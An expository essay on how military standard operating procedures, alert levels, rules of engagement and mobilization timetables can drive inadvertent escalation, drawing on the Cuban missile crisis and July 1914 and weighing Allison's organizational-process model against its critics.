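# How military routines and standard operating procedures escalate crises

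## Alert levels, rules of engagement and other military routines

Armed forces do most of their work by procedure. A standard operating procedure is a rule fixed in advance for what members of an organization should do in a given situation. A routine is any recurring pattern of action, whether written down or learned by practice. These patterns can matter a great deal in an international crisis, when leaders on both sides see a real danger of war. Ships, aircraft and missile crews keep following rules written for other circumstances, and the adversary may mistake their actions for a government decision. Much of the research on this problem concerns the Cold War, especially the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The political scientist Graham Allison (1968) used that crisis to develop a general theory of how governments act in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

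Armed forces need procedures because many people have to act together quickly. To put a bomber force on alert, air crews, mechanics, fuel handlers, guards and controllers at dozens of bases must do different jobs in the right order, without time to talk it over first. Chang and Kornbluh (1998) record in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that on 22 October 1962 the US Air Defense Command moved 161 aircraft to sixteen bases in nine hours. The same day Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers and long-range land-based missiles, began spreading 183 B-47 bombers over 33 civilian and military airfields. Forces cannot improvise moves on this scale. At short notice they can do only what they have rehearsed, so a president who wants something else will probably get a delay or the nearest rehearsed action.

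### Alert levels

An alert level is a graded state of readiness, and changing it activates scripted plans in many units at once. The American scale, DEFCON (for "defense condition"), runs from 5 in peacetime down to 1, when war is imminent. Air & Space Magazine traces it to 1959, when the United States and Canada agreed on five levels after miscommunication during a joint air-defense exercise. Commanders can also raise the level for their own units or for one region, and they have done so at least a dozen times. The only four known worldwide increases were in May 1960, October 1962, October 1973 and September 2001. None went beyond DEFCON 3, though Strategic Air Command alone went to DEFCON 2 in 1962.

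Officials who order an alert set off all the measures that come with it, not only the ones they want. On 11 September 2001, according to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer cited by the magazine, officials knew that DEFCON 3 was poorly suited to an attack by hijacked airliners but ordered it anyway because it was the quickest way to secure the perimeters of American bases. The order also shut the blast doors of the air-defense headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert, and started "continuity of government" routines that restricted the movements of the president and vice president.

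Leaders sometimes want the adversary to notice an alert. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, argued in a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that collects declassified records, that the readiness of American forces was a clear warning to the Soviet bloc and should deter it from any major countermove. This is a serious argument that alerts do not only make crises worse. But an adversary sees all the measures in an alert together and has to guess which ones leaders intended.

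Commanders do not always carry out alert orders in full. On 22 October 1962 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, told Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander in Europe, to try to bring allied forces to a level comparable to DEFCON 3, but gave him discretion. The British prime minister argued against the move, Kennedy sent a personal message about keeping the alliance together, and Norstad left the European forces at their existing alert level.

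### Reconnaissance schedules and interception drills

Planners set the routes, altitudes and times of patrols and reconnaissance flights in advance. Once a senior official has approved the program, the flights usually go ahead unless someone cancels them. Governments can and do intervene. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) describes how Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, barred the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, from flying directly over Cuba from 10 September 1962 because they feared an incident. The White House reversed the ban on 9 October, after reports of Soviet missiles and pressure from the intelligence agencies. The ban had left the United States without direct coverage for a month while the missiles were arriving.

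A routine reconnaissance flight can look to the country below much like preparation for an attack, and sometimes it is both. On 25 October Kennedy and his advisers ordered low-level flights over Cuba partly to watch the missile sites and partly, according to the National Security Archive, to provide cover in case the president approved an air raid. Cuban gunners had no way to tell which purpose a given aircraft served.

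The side intercepting an aircraft also follows a drill. A radar station reports an unknown aircraft, fighters take off, a pilot closes in to identify it, and controllers on the ground decide what to do next. Air & Space Magazine reports that bases in North America could send up more than 100 fighters within ten minutes of identifying a threat, without any heightened alert. Navies have a similar routine for stopping ships. When Admiral George Anderson, the head of the US Navy, briefed Kennedy on 21 October 1962 about stopping ships bound for Cuba, he said the Navy would signal a ship to stop, fire across its bow if it did not respond, and then fire into its rudder. Kennedy worried that the last shot might destroy the ship, and Anderson assured him that the Navy could cripple a vessel without sinking it.

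### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are orders that say when, where and against whom a unit may use force without further permission. They convey a government's policy to a captain or pilot who may be unable to contact a superior. They are also meant to prevent escalation. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in the US Army's handbook for military lawyers, includes among their purposes keeping American actions from pushing a potential opponent into a "self-defense" response.

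The American standing rules date from 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) has released them with many passages blacked out. They are permissive by design, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic to accomplish a mission unless a higher authority has restricted it. A unit commander also has the right and the obligation to defend the unit, and supplementary orders that tighten the rules for a particular mission do not remove either.

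A commander may fire in self-defense on two grounds. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated. It includes force used directly to impede the forces' mission. Hostile intent is the *threat* of imminent force against the same targets, or a threat of force to impede the mission. The first has already happened when the commander responds. The second is a judgment about what somebody is about to do, and it can permit a unit to fire first. (There is also a shortcut. Once the proper authority declares a force hostile, American units may attack it without waiting for either.)

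Much therefore depends on the word "imminent", which the rules leave fairly open. Officers at any level may judge what is imminent from the facts known to them at the time, and the word "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous." The parts of the document on sea and air operations list some indicators of hostile intent but note that no list of actions will define it in all cases. The rules also limit the use of force. When time and circumstances permit, forces should warn the other side and let it withdraw. Before firing at an aircraft, a commander should consider whether it is a civilian flight, a defector, a hijacked plane, or a crew that is lost or in distress. A response may involve more force than the provocation did, but no more than the situation requires.

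If two warships are a few miles apart under rules of this kind, one captain may send the crew to battle stations and switch on a fire-control radar as a precaution. The other captain sees this as evidence of hostile intent and takes the same precautions, although neither has broken a rule or wanted a fight. Forces are tightly coupled when a move by one side quickly forces a response from the other like this, and their governments may learn of the exchange only after it is over. Hayes (1989), in *Naval Rules of Engagement*, drew on service as a naval officer and on the Navy's experience in the Persian Gulf, and found that factors other than the written rules also play a significant role in the decision to use force.

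### From routine to escalation

The path from a procedure to a more dangerous crisis has five steps:

1. A leader gives a general order, such as to raise readiness, or gives no order at all.
2. Units carry out the actions they have prepared for that order, or for that date on the calendar.
3. The leader does not know about some of these actions.
4. The adversary detects them and reads an intention into them.
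5. The adversary's forces respond by their own procedures, and the first side now has something alarming to interpret.

The result is inadvertent escalation, in which trained people deliberately take actions that raise the level of conflict without anyone intending that effect.

An episode in Turkey shows how easily the early steps can happen. In 1959 the United States had agreed to station nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles there that could reach the Soviet Union. On 22 October 1962, the day Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, American forces formally handed over the first Jupiter site to the Turkish air force. Kennedy was worried about these missiles, and that same day he had their commanders instructed to destroy or disable them if anyone tried to fire them without his permission. Yet Chang and Kornbluh write that American decision-makers were apparently unaware of the handover, although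 the Turks publicized it and Moscow probably detected it. Their entry records no Soviet reaction. The episode is good evidence for the first three steps, suggestive evidence for the fourth, and no evidence for the fifth.

Officials recognized the risk in another routine event, a scheduled rocket launch. A Thor-Delta was due to leave Cape Canaveral on 24 October on a course toward the Soviet Union. U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, thought the moment far too sensitive, and the Pentagon postponed the launch. The rocket went up on 27 October, which turned out to be the most dangerous day of the crisis.

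In this kind of escalation, the equipment works and the units follow their orders. That separates it from a technical accident, such as a missile that fires because of a faulty circuit, and from disobedience, such as an officer who attacks against orders. *Use of Naval Force in Crises* (Bouchard 1988) draws the same distinction, separating authorized actions that leaders did not anticipate from military accidents and deliberate unauthorized acts. Better wiring and stricter discipline would not fix a procedure that does not suit the situation. Bouchard calls it decoupling when forces on the scene act in ways that no longer fit the leaders' strategy. The dissertation lists seven possible causes of decoupling, and only one is deliberate disobedience. The others include poor communications, a fast tactical pace, ambiguous orders and bad guidance in standing instructions.

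Real events often combine routine and error. On 27 October 1962, an American U-2 on a routine mission flew into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error. Escalation can also stop at any point, since a leader may know the procedure well, an adversary may recognize the action as routine, or a local commander may decide to wait.

### The Cuban missile crisis in outline

The U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962* describes a confrontation that the White House and the Kremlin conducted themselves, with relatively little input from their bureaucracies. That description is fair for the main choices but fits their execution less well. Hundreds of ships, aircraft and missile crews carried out those choices, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, spent night after night at the Pentagon and kept visiting the Navy's operations room to check on the blockade.

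In April 1961 the United States, under President John F. Kennedy, backed a failed invasion of Cuba by exiles at the Bay of Pigs. In July 1962 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, and the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, secretly agreed to put Soviet nuclear missiles on the island to deter another attempt. The United States already had its own missiles in Europe. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* counts 15 Jupiters in Turkey, 30 in Italy and 60 Thors in Britain.

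- 14 October: A U-2 photographs missile sites under construction in western Cuba. Analysts identify them the next day.
- 16 October: Bundy tells Kennedy, who gathers a group of advisers later known as the ExComm. They discuss air strikes, an invasion and a blockade.
- 18 October: The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assures Kennedy that Soviet aid to Cuba is defensive. Kennedy does not reveal what he knows. The Joint Chiefs recommend an air strike.
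- 21 October: Kennedy gives final approval to a naval blockade. The government calls it a "quarantine", because a blockade in law implies a state of war.
- 22 October: Kennedy announces the quarantine on television. American forces go to DEFCON 3, except the Air Force in Europe.
- 23 October: Castro puts the Cuban armed forces on their highest alert.
- 24 October: The quarantine takes effect at 10 a.m. Soviet ships suspected of carrying military equipment stop or turn back. Strategic Air Command goes to DEFCON 2.
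- 25 October: The US Navy intercepts the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* but does not board it, and the ship goes on to Havana.
- 26 October: The Navy boards the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter, without incident. Khrushchev writes to Kennedy, offering a settlement in return for a promise not to invade Cuba.
- 27 October: A second message from Khrushchev demands the removal of the Jupiters from Turkey. Soviet forces shoot down a U-2 over Cuba. That night Kennedy answers the first message and ignores the second. His brother Robert, the attorney general, privately tells the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters will leave Turkey soon, provided this stays out of any public agreement.
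- 28 October: Khrushchev announces that the Soviet Union will dismantle the missiles and take them home.

The United States lifted the quarantine on 20 November, after the Soviet Union had also agreed to withdraw its IL-28 bombers from Cuba. The United States removed the Jupiter missiles from Turkey in April 1963.

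## The organizational-process account and its critics

Historians usually explain a government's move in a crisis by what the government wanted to achieve. On that view, Kennedy chose a blockade because it showed resolve and still left Khrushchev room to retreat. Allison called this Model I, the rational policy model, and set out two alternatives. In Model II, the organizational-process account, a government's action results from large organizations following their routines, while in Model III it results from bargaining among officials who want different things.

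An analyst using Model I would treat every detail of an adversary's deployment as a clue to intention. If Model II is right, looking for a subtle plan in those details is a mistake, because most of them come from manuals and training.

### Allison's Model II

Allison compared the rehearsed actions of armed forces to football, in which the quarterback calls a play that all eleven players have practiced. He called such a play a "program", a cluster of procedures that produces one particular action, such as building a military installation. An organization's repertoire of ready programs is always small. Leaders can choose and combine programs, but they cannot change one much once it is running. According to Allison, the tsar in July 1914 could order only full mobilization or none.

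Organizations write their programs for the future they expect. The US Tactical Air Command expected to fight enemy aircraft, so it designed planes and trained pilots for air combat. It was more likely to be needed to support ground troops in Vietnam, but that had little effect on its plans.

This reasoning led to Allison's best-known claim, that leaders can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" large organizations. Franklin Roosevelt had complained that changing anything in the Navy was like punching a feather bed, which ended up just as it was before. Sometimes an order from the top has no effect. After a war warning in November 1941, General Douglas MacArthur ordered the heavy bombers in the Philippines moved to a safer airfield. The Army went on reinforcing the island, which it knew how to do, and had not moved the bombers when the Japanese attacked. Allison also anticipated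 an obvious counterexample, McNamara's reforms at the Pentagon, and answered it by citing the F-111B, which McNamara pressed on the Navy and the Navy rejected.

Allison's rule of inference in Model II is that "the best prediction of t+1 is t." An analyst explains what a government is doing today by looking at what its organizations were doing yesterday, and forecasts what it will do tomorrow from what they are doing today.

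Allison illustrates this with Pearl Harbor, drawing on a history by Roberta Wohlstetter. By 7 December 1941 Admiral Husband Kimmel, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, had received a war warning, a report that Japan had changed its codes, and decoded messages ordering Japanese embassies to destroy their code machines. Anyone who assumed a competent, rational actor would have expected to find the fleet at sea, aircraft on patrol and a fully staffed warning center. None of this was the case, and the Navy followed the same routine as the day before.

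Most of these ideas came from the study of business firms and public administration. Herbert Simon had argued in the 1940s that people have too little time and knowledge to weigh every option, so they rely on habits and rules. Simon and James March, and later March and Richard Cyert, developed this into a theory of how organizations decide. Allison credited this work. He also admitted that his propositions were only tendencies and had little evidence behind them, since hardly anyone had yet studied how foreign-policy organizations behave.

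Allison's inference rule is less definite than it looks, because its full wording covers two very different cases: an organization must yesterday have been doing something very similar *or have had a routine for doing it*. Strategic Air Command began scattering its B-47s to civilian airfields on 22 October 1962. An observer could have predicted this well from its plans, but not from what it was doing the day before. Allison also allowed that organizations change sharply in response to major crises, which makes the model hard to test in a crisis.

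### Simple rules and complicated behavior

The most probing criticism of this logic came from Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*. They considered Model II one of the strongest parts of Allison's work and mostly did not address the history of the missile crisis. They objected to his assumption that simple rules produce simple, predictable behavior. Basic arithmetic is enough to show that simple rules need not do so.

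Suppose an organization sets each decision from the one before by a fixed rule:

x(next) = 3.7 × x × (1 − x)

x is a number between 0 and 1, which might be the share of a squadron's aircraft on patrol. If x starts at 0.4, the next value is 3.7 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.888. Applying the same rule to 0.888 gives 0.368. The next eight values are 0.861, 0.444, 0.913, 0.293, 0.766, 0.664, 0.826 and 0.532.

Nothing in the rule is random, and the organization needs to remember only its last decision, yet the series looks like noise. Allison's forecasting rule, which predicts each value from the one before, misses by 0.40 on average, while guessing 0.5 every time misses by only 0.23. Small errors in the starting value also grow. If the squadron starts at 0.401, the tenth new value is 0.592 instead of 0.532, and four steps later the two series are at 0.49 and 0.73.

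Probably no navy runs on an equation like this, and Bendor and Hammond did not suggest that one does. They were making a logical argument. With 2 in place of 3.7, the same rule settles at 0.5 almost at once, and Allison's forecast becomes nearly perfect. Whether a rule makes an organization predictable therefore depends on the rule.

Their other main example, Tit for Tat, is closer to a crisis. It is a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting, or acting against the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A Tit for Tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against someone who always defects, this player cooperates once and never again. Two Tit for Tat players will cooperate in every round as long as each sees the other's moves correctly.

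Bendor and Hammond pointed out that random disturbances make even this pairing erratic. Suppose that in round 3 player B mistakes a cooperative move by player A for a hostile one:

| Round | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cooperates, but B sees a defection | Cooperates |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects, in reply to the move B thought it saw |
| 5 | Defects, in reply to round 4 | Cooperates |
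| 6 | Cooperates | Defects, in reply to round 5 |

They keep taking turns retaliating. If B misreads A again in round 6, both players defect from round 7 onward. A different mistake could just as easily restore cooperation.

This version should worry anyone concerned with inadvertent escalation more than Allison's does. If military routines were as repetitive as he described, an adversary could watch them for a few years and learn to discount them. A feud that starts from one misreading is much harder to predict.

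Decisions are also hard to predict when an organization has many rules. Judges are supposed to follow precedent, but as Bendor and Hammond observed, an outsider who knows every precedent may still not know which one a judge will apply. Rules of engagement pose a similar problem, because two competent officers could disagree about whether a threat is "imminent".

A conditional version of Model II survives these criticisms. In this version, an organization's rules stay fairly constant, but its behavior depends on the circumstances that trigger them. A disaster relief agency following the same detailed plan may act entirely differently from one day to the next because a flood has begun. Forecasting its actions requires knowing both the plan and the conditions it will face.

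### Organizations compared with individuals

Bendor and Hammond also thought Allison was too quick to infer an organization's limits from a person's. While a person can attend to only one part of a problem at a time, an organization can divide the problem, work on all the parts at once, and employ specialists who rely less on guesswork in their own field.

An organization can also make itself more reliable by duplicating work. When the US Navy developed the Polaris missile, it set several teams to work independently on a key component. If each of n teams has a probability p of finishing on time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With three teams that each have a 50 percent chance, this is 87.5 percent, so the organization is more reliable than any of its teams. But the formula assumes that the teams fail independently, and military units that learned from the same manual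 and depend on the same warning system may well all make the same mistake at the same time.

Simon viewed routines much more favorably than Allison did. In *Administrative Behavior* he praised habit because it leaves attention free for whatever is new in a situation. Bendor and Hammond attributed the difference to the standard each man used. Simon compared organizations with real people, who forget things and run out of time, while Allison seems to have compared them with the perfectly rational actor of Model I, next to which any bureaucracy looks clumsy. Bendor and Hammond asked how well the United States could have found the missiles in Cuba or conducted the blockade if it had needed to invent every procedure on the spot.

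Anyone who blames routines for the dangers of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis has to make a difficult comparison between the danger a routine caused and what the same people would have done without one in the hours they had.

### Whether leaders can control routines

The claim that leaders can only disturb their organizations has also drawn objections. The political scientist Stephen Krasner, whom Bendor and Hammond quote, argued in 1972 that presidents choose the heads of the large bureaucracies and can compel them to produce alternatives by giving an issue time and attention. Even when a president is not watching, officials have reason to respect his values, since crossing him may anger him. Krasner's argument is mainly an objection to Model III, but it applies here as well.

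Presidents have limited attention, however. Bouchard found that in October 1962 Kennedy was paying attention to only a very small portion of the operations in progress. Krasner's argument is therefore strongest for one ship or flight that a president has singled out, and weakest for a worldwide alert.

The discovery of the Soviet missiles partly supports both views. No U-2 flew over western Cuba between 5 September and 14 October. Allison attributed the gap to the ordinary workings of the intelligence agencies, in which a committee feared losing another aircraft and the Air Force and the CIA then delayed the flight for ten days while they argued over whose pilot should fly. But much of the gap resulted from Rusk and Bundy's ban on direct flights, which shows senior officials exercising effective control. The quarrel over pilots still fits Allison's account, but it cannot explain all ten days,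 since the ban was still in force for the first five.

Routines may also be less fixed than Allison supposed. For *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, Feldman (2000) spent four years and about 1,750 hours with the housing department of a large American state university to learn what keeps routines stable. She followed annual routines such as hiring staff and moving 10,000 students into their rooms. Most of these routines were changing substantially, even though she had picked them because they seemed the least likely to change.

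One routine was the inspection of rooms for damage, which staff often did after the students had left. Parents paid the bills without complaint, and building managers disliked this because the students learned nothing from it. One manager began having staff go through an inventory with the roommates before they moved out, and by the end of the four years every building did the same. The people doing the work made this change because the results fell short of what they wanted, without an order or a crisis forcing them to. Other changes opened up possibilities that nobody had planned. Central screening of job applicants produced a more uniform staff, which allowed administrators to train specialists in problems such as eating disorders. Many building managers were unhappy with the screening because they wanted varied teams.

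Feldman's findings from a student residence may not apply well to a missile base. She deliberately chose routines that leave people some discretion, and procedures for nuclear weapons leave very little. Her mechanism also needs repetition, because people adjust a routine in response to how it went last time. Crews fly patrols and intercept aircraft constantly, so those routines have many chances to drift from the manual. Worldwide alerts come years apart, and their plans are more likely to become outdated. Drift may make a routine safer if crews learn restraint from experience, but a leader who has read the procedure may still not know what the unit will do.

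Allison had meanwhile turned the paper into a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*. The revised edition, written with Philip Zelikow (Allison and Zelikow 1999), added material from Soviet and American archives and renamed Model II "organizational behavior", but kept the three models and the central premise that an analyst's assumptions shape the conclusions. According to Hood (2020), in *Crisis Management and Decision-Making*, Allison and Zelikow also argued that the analysis applies below the level of national strategy, for instance inside military organizations working in very unpredictable conditions.

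The historian Barton Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2000) that the new edition of *Essence of Decision* neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the conceptual problems of the first. Bendor and Hammond had already pointed out that the first edition does not make clear whether the organizations in Model II share a goal or compete with each other. If they compete, Model II is hard to distinguish from Model III, and the dispute between the Air Force and the CIA could be evidence for either.

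### Stratified interaction

Bouchard offers a narrower theory that is easier to test. It concerns only what happens between the forces of two sides in a crisis, and it divides that into three levels: political (between national leaders), strategic (between major commands) and tactical (between the forces on the scene). Interaction is "stratified" when the exchanges at each level run partly on their own. This tends to happen under three conditions:

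- **Delegated control.** Commanders act on standing orders, rules of engagement and general missions, and leaders do not direct each move.
- **Tight coupling.** Commanders on the scene have their own information about the other side's forces and can react to it without waiting for the capital.
- **Acute crisis.** Both governments are using their forces to send political signals, which brings those forces close together.

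Stratification is not necessarily bad. A captain may act without any guidance from the capital and do just what the president would have wanted. It becomes dangerous when it leads to decoupling, for which Bouchard's full list of possible causes is:

1. Communications are slow, overloaded or broken.
2. Something impairs decision-making at the top.
3. Events on the scene move too fast for leaders to follow.
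4. Orders are ambiguous or ambivalent.
5. Orders make no tactical sense.
6. Standing guidance does not suit the situation.
7. Commanders deliberately act without authority.

To establish decoupling, an analyst must find one of these causes and also show that commanders made different decisions from those the leaders would have made in support of their own strategy. This second requirement makes the theory stricter than Allison's, because a leader's ignorance of a routine counts only if it led to such a difference.

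Bouchard applied the test to eight cases involving the US Navy. Four were crises: the Taiwan Strait in 1958, Cuba in 1962, and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The other four were attacks on American ships between 1964 and 1987. All eight had possible causes of decoupling. In every case communications were too slow or unreliable for direct control, and in five the tactical pace was also a problem. Serious decoupling was still rare. In most cases commanders acted on their own authority but broadly supported the president's aims. Bouchard found no case in which leaders directly controlled their forces on the scene.

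The clearest failure came in the Taiwan Strait. Communist China had been shelling Quemoy, an island held by the Chinese Nationalists, and American warships were escorting Nationalist supply convoys there. In October 1958 China announced a ceasefire on condition that the escorts stop. Eisenhower suspended them on 6 October, but the Navy escorted two more convoys the next day before the order reached the commander on the scene. China let it pass. In 1973 the White House kept the Sixth Fleet in small, fixed areas of the Mediterranean to avoid sending the wrong signal. That left the ships exposed to Soviet missiles, and their commanders targeted the Soviet ships in return. Bouchard counts this only as a possible case of decoupling.

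Commanders' caution seems to have kept these episodes from getting worse, as does the fact that they mostly followed standing guidance and that their superiors checked the first reports of an incident before acting on them. The two sides also observed some unspoken rules and could talk to each other. In the Cuban crisis, it helped that stopping merchant ships and tracking submarines are slow work, and that Khrushchev chose not to challenge the blockade.

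The theory's list of causes is so broad that at least one is nearly always present, so finding one does little to predict whether decoupling will follow. The second half of the test requires a judgment about what leaders would have decided, and Bouchard does not apply it consistently. Bouchard reports that commanders' decisions in the Tonkin Gulf clashes of August 1964 did not diverge from their leaders' objectives, but still classifies the episode as decoupling. None of the four crises led to war between the United States and its adversary, so they cannot show how a clash between ships would turn into war. The evidence about decisions inside the Soviet and Chinese forces is also much thinner than the American evidence.

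### Evidence for and against each version

In its strict form, Allison's claim is that an organization's behavior today resembles its behavior yesterday, which is easy to check against logs and orders. Pearl Harbor supports the claim, but any alert that changes overnight what thousands of people are doing counts against it.

The looser claim, that forces act out routines they already had, requires evidence of a procedure that predates the crisis and matches in detail what the units did. Even a good match can mislead. In September 1962 Soviet crews in Cuba laid out anti-aircraft missiles in a trapezoid, a pattern that, Allison recounts, an American intelligence officer recognized from sites that protected strategic missiles in the Soviet Union. A layout that protects missiles well in one country may also do so in another, so the match doesn't prove that the crews were simply following routine.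 Bendor and Hammond make the same point about the strategic missile sites in Cuba, which may have followed their usual pattern for sound engineering reasons. Stronger evidence would be details that made no sense for the leaders' purpose, or worked against it, and that units carried out anyway because the procedure included them. Evidence against the claim would be a unit that dropped its procedure mid-crisis because a leader asked it to, and then did something unrehearsed well.

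Testing Bouchard's theory requires records of what the leaders wanted at the time, preferably written before they knew the outcome, and of what the commander decided. The theory gains support if the leaders' wishes and the commander's decisions diverge when one of the seven causes appears and match again when it goes away. It loses support if forces on the scene stay under direct political control even though all three conditions hold, or if tactical exchanges become independent of that control when the conditions are absent. A leader's silence afterwards is weak evidence either way. When Soviet ships harassed the American carrier *America* on 8 June 1967, the commanders on the scene responded under standing Navy policy. Bouchard found no evidence that President Johnson disapproved, which may mean that Johnson agreed with them or only that nobody asked him.

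## Mobilization plans in July 1914

Allison's example of a tsar who could order full mobilization or none comes from the crisis that began the First World War. On 28 June 1914 an assassin in Sarajevo killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and, with German backing, prepared to attack it. Russia, which was allied with France, took Serbia's side. Within six weeks all of these countries and Britain were at war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor called this a "war by timetable". Barbara Tuchman wrote that heads of state tried to back away, but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward." Marc Trachtenberg, who wrote the main essay in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), thinks such claims are popular partly because they excuse the politicians.

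### What mobilization involved

In peacetime a European army was much smaller than the force its government expected to fight with. On mobilization, reservists reported to depots to collect uniforms and rifles. Trains then carried the units to concentration areas near the frontier, where they formed up into armies. Because a huge number of trains had to share a few main lines, staff officers wrote the timetables in advance. Prussia had planned its wars of the 1860s and 1870s so well that the other great powers copied its general staff, as Seligmann (2019) explains in *Pre-war Military Planning*.

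According to the 1914-1918-online encyclopedia article *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (2014), German intelligence estimated in 1906 that Russia would need 30 days to mobilize. The Russian General Staff put the figure at 16 to 18 days in 1911 and 13 to 15 in 1913, though troops from the Caucasus and Central Asia would take 40. Germany needed 12 days and Austria-Hungary 16. If these estimates are comparable, Germany's lead over Russia had shrunk from 18 days to between one and three. Russia could erase a lead that small by starting to mobilize three days early without Germany noticing.

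An alliance agreed in the 1890s also obliged both France and Russia to mobilize if Germany, Austria-Hungary or Italy did. However, Herwig (2011) points out in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?* that no treaty required any government to go to war in 1914.

### The German plan

German planners expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff, wanted to beat France first, because Russian armies could retreat almost without limit. In his memorandum of December 1905, he judged the line of French fortresses from Belfort to Verdun extremely difficult to attack. He proposed to go around it through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army about forty days after mobilization, and then send the troops east by train.

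1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021) describes two changes by his successor, Helmuth von Moltke, that left less room for diplomacy. Moltke expected a long war, in which a neutral Netherlands could go on importing goods for a blockaded Germany, so he took the country out of the invasion route. The army now had to pass through a narrower corridor in Belgium, blocked by the fortress of Liège, which German troops would have to seize in the first days. Then in 1913 Moltke dropped the alternative plan for a main deployment in the east, which meant Germany could not fight Russia without fighting France first.

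A Russian or French army could mobilize and then wait at the frontier while governments talked, but German mobilization led almost directly into the invasion of a neutral country. According to 1914-1918-online, Germany's political leaders explicitly approved the operational planning.

States rushed to mobilize because of their beliefs about war as well as their reliance on railways. Van Evera (1984) argued that Europeans increasingly expected attackers to have the advantage and wars to be short, although machine guns and barbed wire favored the defender. Moltke doubted that the war would be short, but he kept a plan that depended on winning quickly in the west.

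### The Russian plans

Russia's plans were more flexible on paper. In 1912 its generals worked out mobilization schedule 19, which had two variants. If Germany attacked France, four Russian armies would face Austria-Hungary and two would face Germany. If Germany attacked Russia, one of the four would go to the German front instead. Schedule 20, ratified in 1913, kept much the same deployment. Neither variant was a plan for war against Austria-Hungary alone.

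In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, at first favored mobilizing only against Austria-Hungary. Russian officers objected on technical grounds. A partial mobilization would send thirteen corps to the Austrian front. If Germany then came to Austria-Hungary's aid, Russia would have to call up everyone else while trains and reservists were already following a different plan. The general mobilization would fall into confusion, and Poland and the border with East Prussia would be nearly defenseless just as the Germans arrived.

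Russia also had a milder option, the "period preparatory to war", during which the army could take steps to speed up a later mobilization. Tsar Nicholas II had approved the regulation for it in March 1913. To start this period, the war, navy and foreign ministers first had to agree that war was inevitable. An emergency cabinet meeting would then review their decision, and the tsar would give final approval.

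### From 25 July to 4 August

Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July, with two days to answer. The MIT course handout *The Origins of World War I* gives the hour of many of the decisions that followed.

- 25 July: At 4 p.m. Russia orders preparatory measures, two hours before Serbia's time runs out. Serbia refuses to let Austrian officials take part in its inquiry into the murder. Austria-Hungary orders mobilization against Serbia that evening, and France begins quiet preparations of its own.
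- 27 July: Germany learns of the Russian measures. Its foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, says Germany would accept a Russian mobilization aimed only at Austria-Hungary.
- 28 July: Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia, though its army will not be ready to attack until 12 August. Kaiser Wilhelm II finally reads the Serbian reply, sees no remaining cause for war, and proposes that the Austrians halt in Belgrade. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, sends Vienna a much milder message.
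- 29 July: The Austrians bombard Belgrade. Nicholas approves general mobilization, changes his mind that evening, and lets only a partial mobilization go ahead.
- 30 July: At about 3 a.m. Bethmann urges Austria-Hungary to accept a settlement. At 2 p.m. Moltke urges it to mobilize at once and promises that Germany will follow. Russia orders general mobilization at 5 p.m. Late that day, before hearing of this, German leaders agree to decide by noon on the 31st whether to mobilize.
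- 31 July: Germany declares a state of war emergency and demands that Russia stop its military preparations.
- 1 August: France and Germany order general mobilization, and Germany declares war on Russia.
- 3 August: Belgium refuses to let German troops through. Germany declares war on France.
- 4 August: German troops invade Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany.

### Whether the tsar had only two options

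Allison's claim is wrong if taken literally. Nicholas used three different measures within six days: the preparatory period, a partial mobilization and a general one. He also called off a general mobilization that he had already approved, and the army obeyed. Both civilians and soldiers persuaded him to reverse himself again on 30 July. Herwig lists Sazonov and the agriculture minister, Alexander Krivoshein, among his advisers, alongside the chief of staff and the war minister.

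It is more defensible to make the weaker claim that Russia had no plan for a partial mobilization that it could safely expand later. Tsar Nicholas II could order a partial mobilization, but only by accepting a risk that his generals considered intolerable.

The partial mobilization was also broader than its name suggests. According to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, Russia mobilized thirteen corps against Austria-Hungary's eight, along with its Black Sea and Baltic fleets. Austria-Hungary had no coast on the Baltic, so German officers could reasonably conclude that this part of the order concerned them.

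Kaiser Wilhelm had fewer choices than the tsar. On 1 August a telegram from the German ambassador in London raised hopes that Britain would keep France out of the war, and Wilhelm told Moltke to send the army east instead. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men. Moltke was largely responsible for this problem because he had dropped the eastern plan the year before. The British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding, and Wilhelm let the advance in the west go ahead that night, so nobody found out whether the railways could have handled the change.

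### What the leaders understood

The organizational-process account is most persuasive when leaders do not know what their procedures will do. Trachtenberg argues that in 1914 they mostly did know. The Russians understood that Germany might respond to their preparations and that the crisis could then escalate very quickly, because the German plan depended on mobilizing faster than Russia. They had a fair idea of that plan. The war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, later recalled agreeing with the French chief of staff in 1912 that Germany would try to defeat France before turning on Russia.

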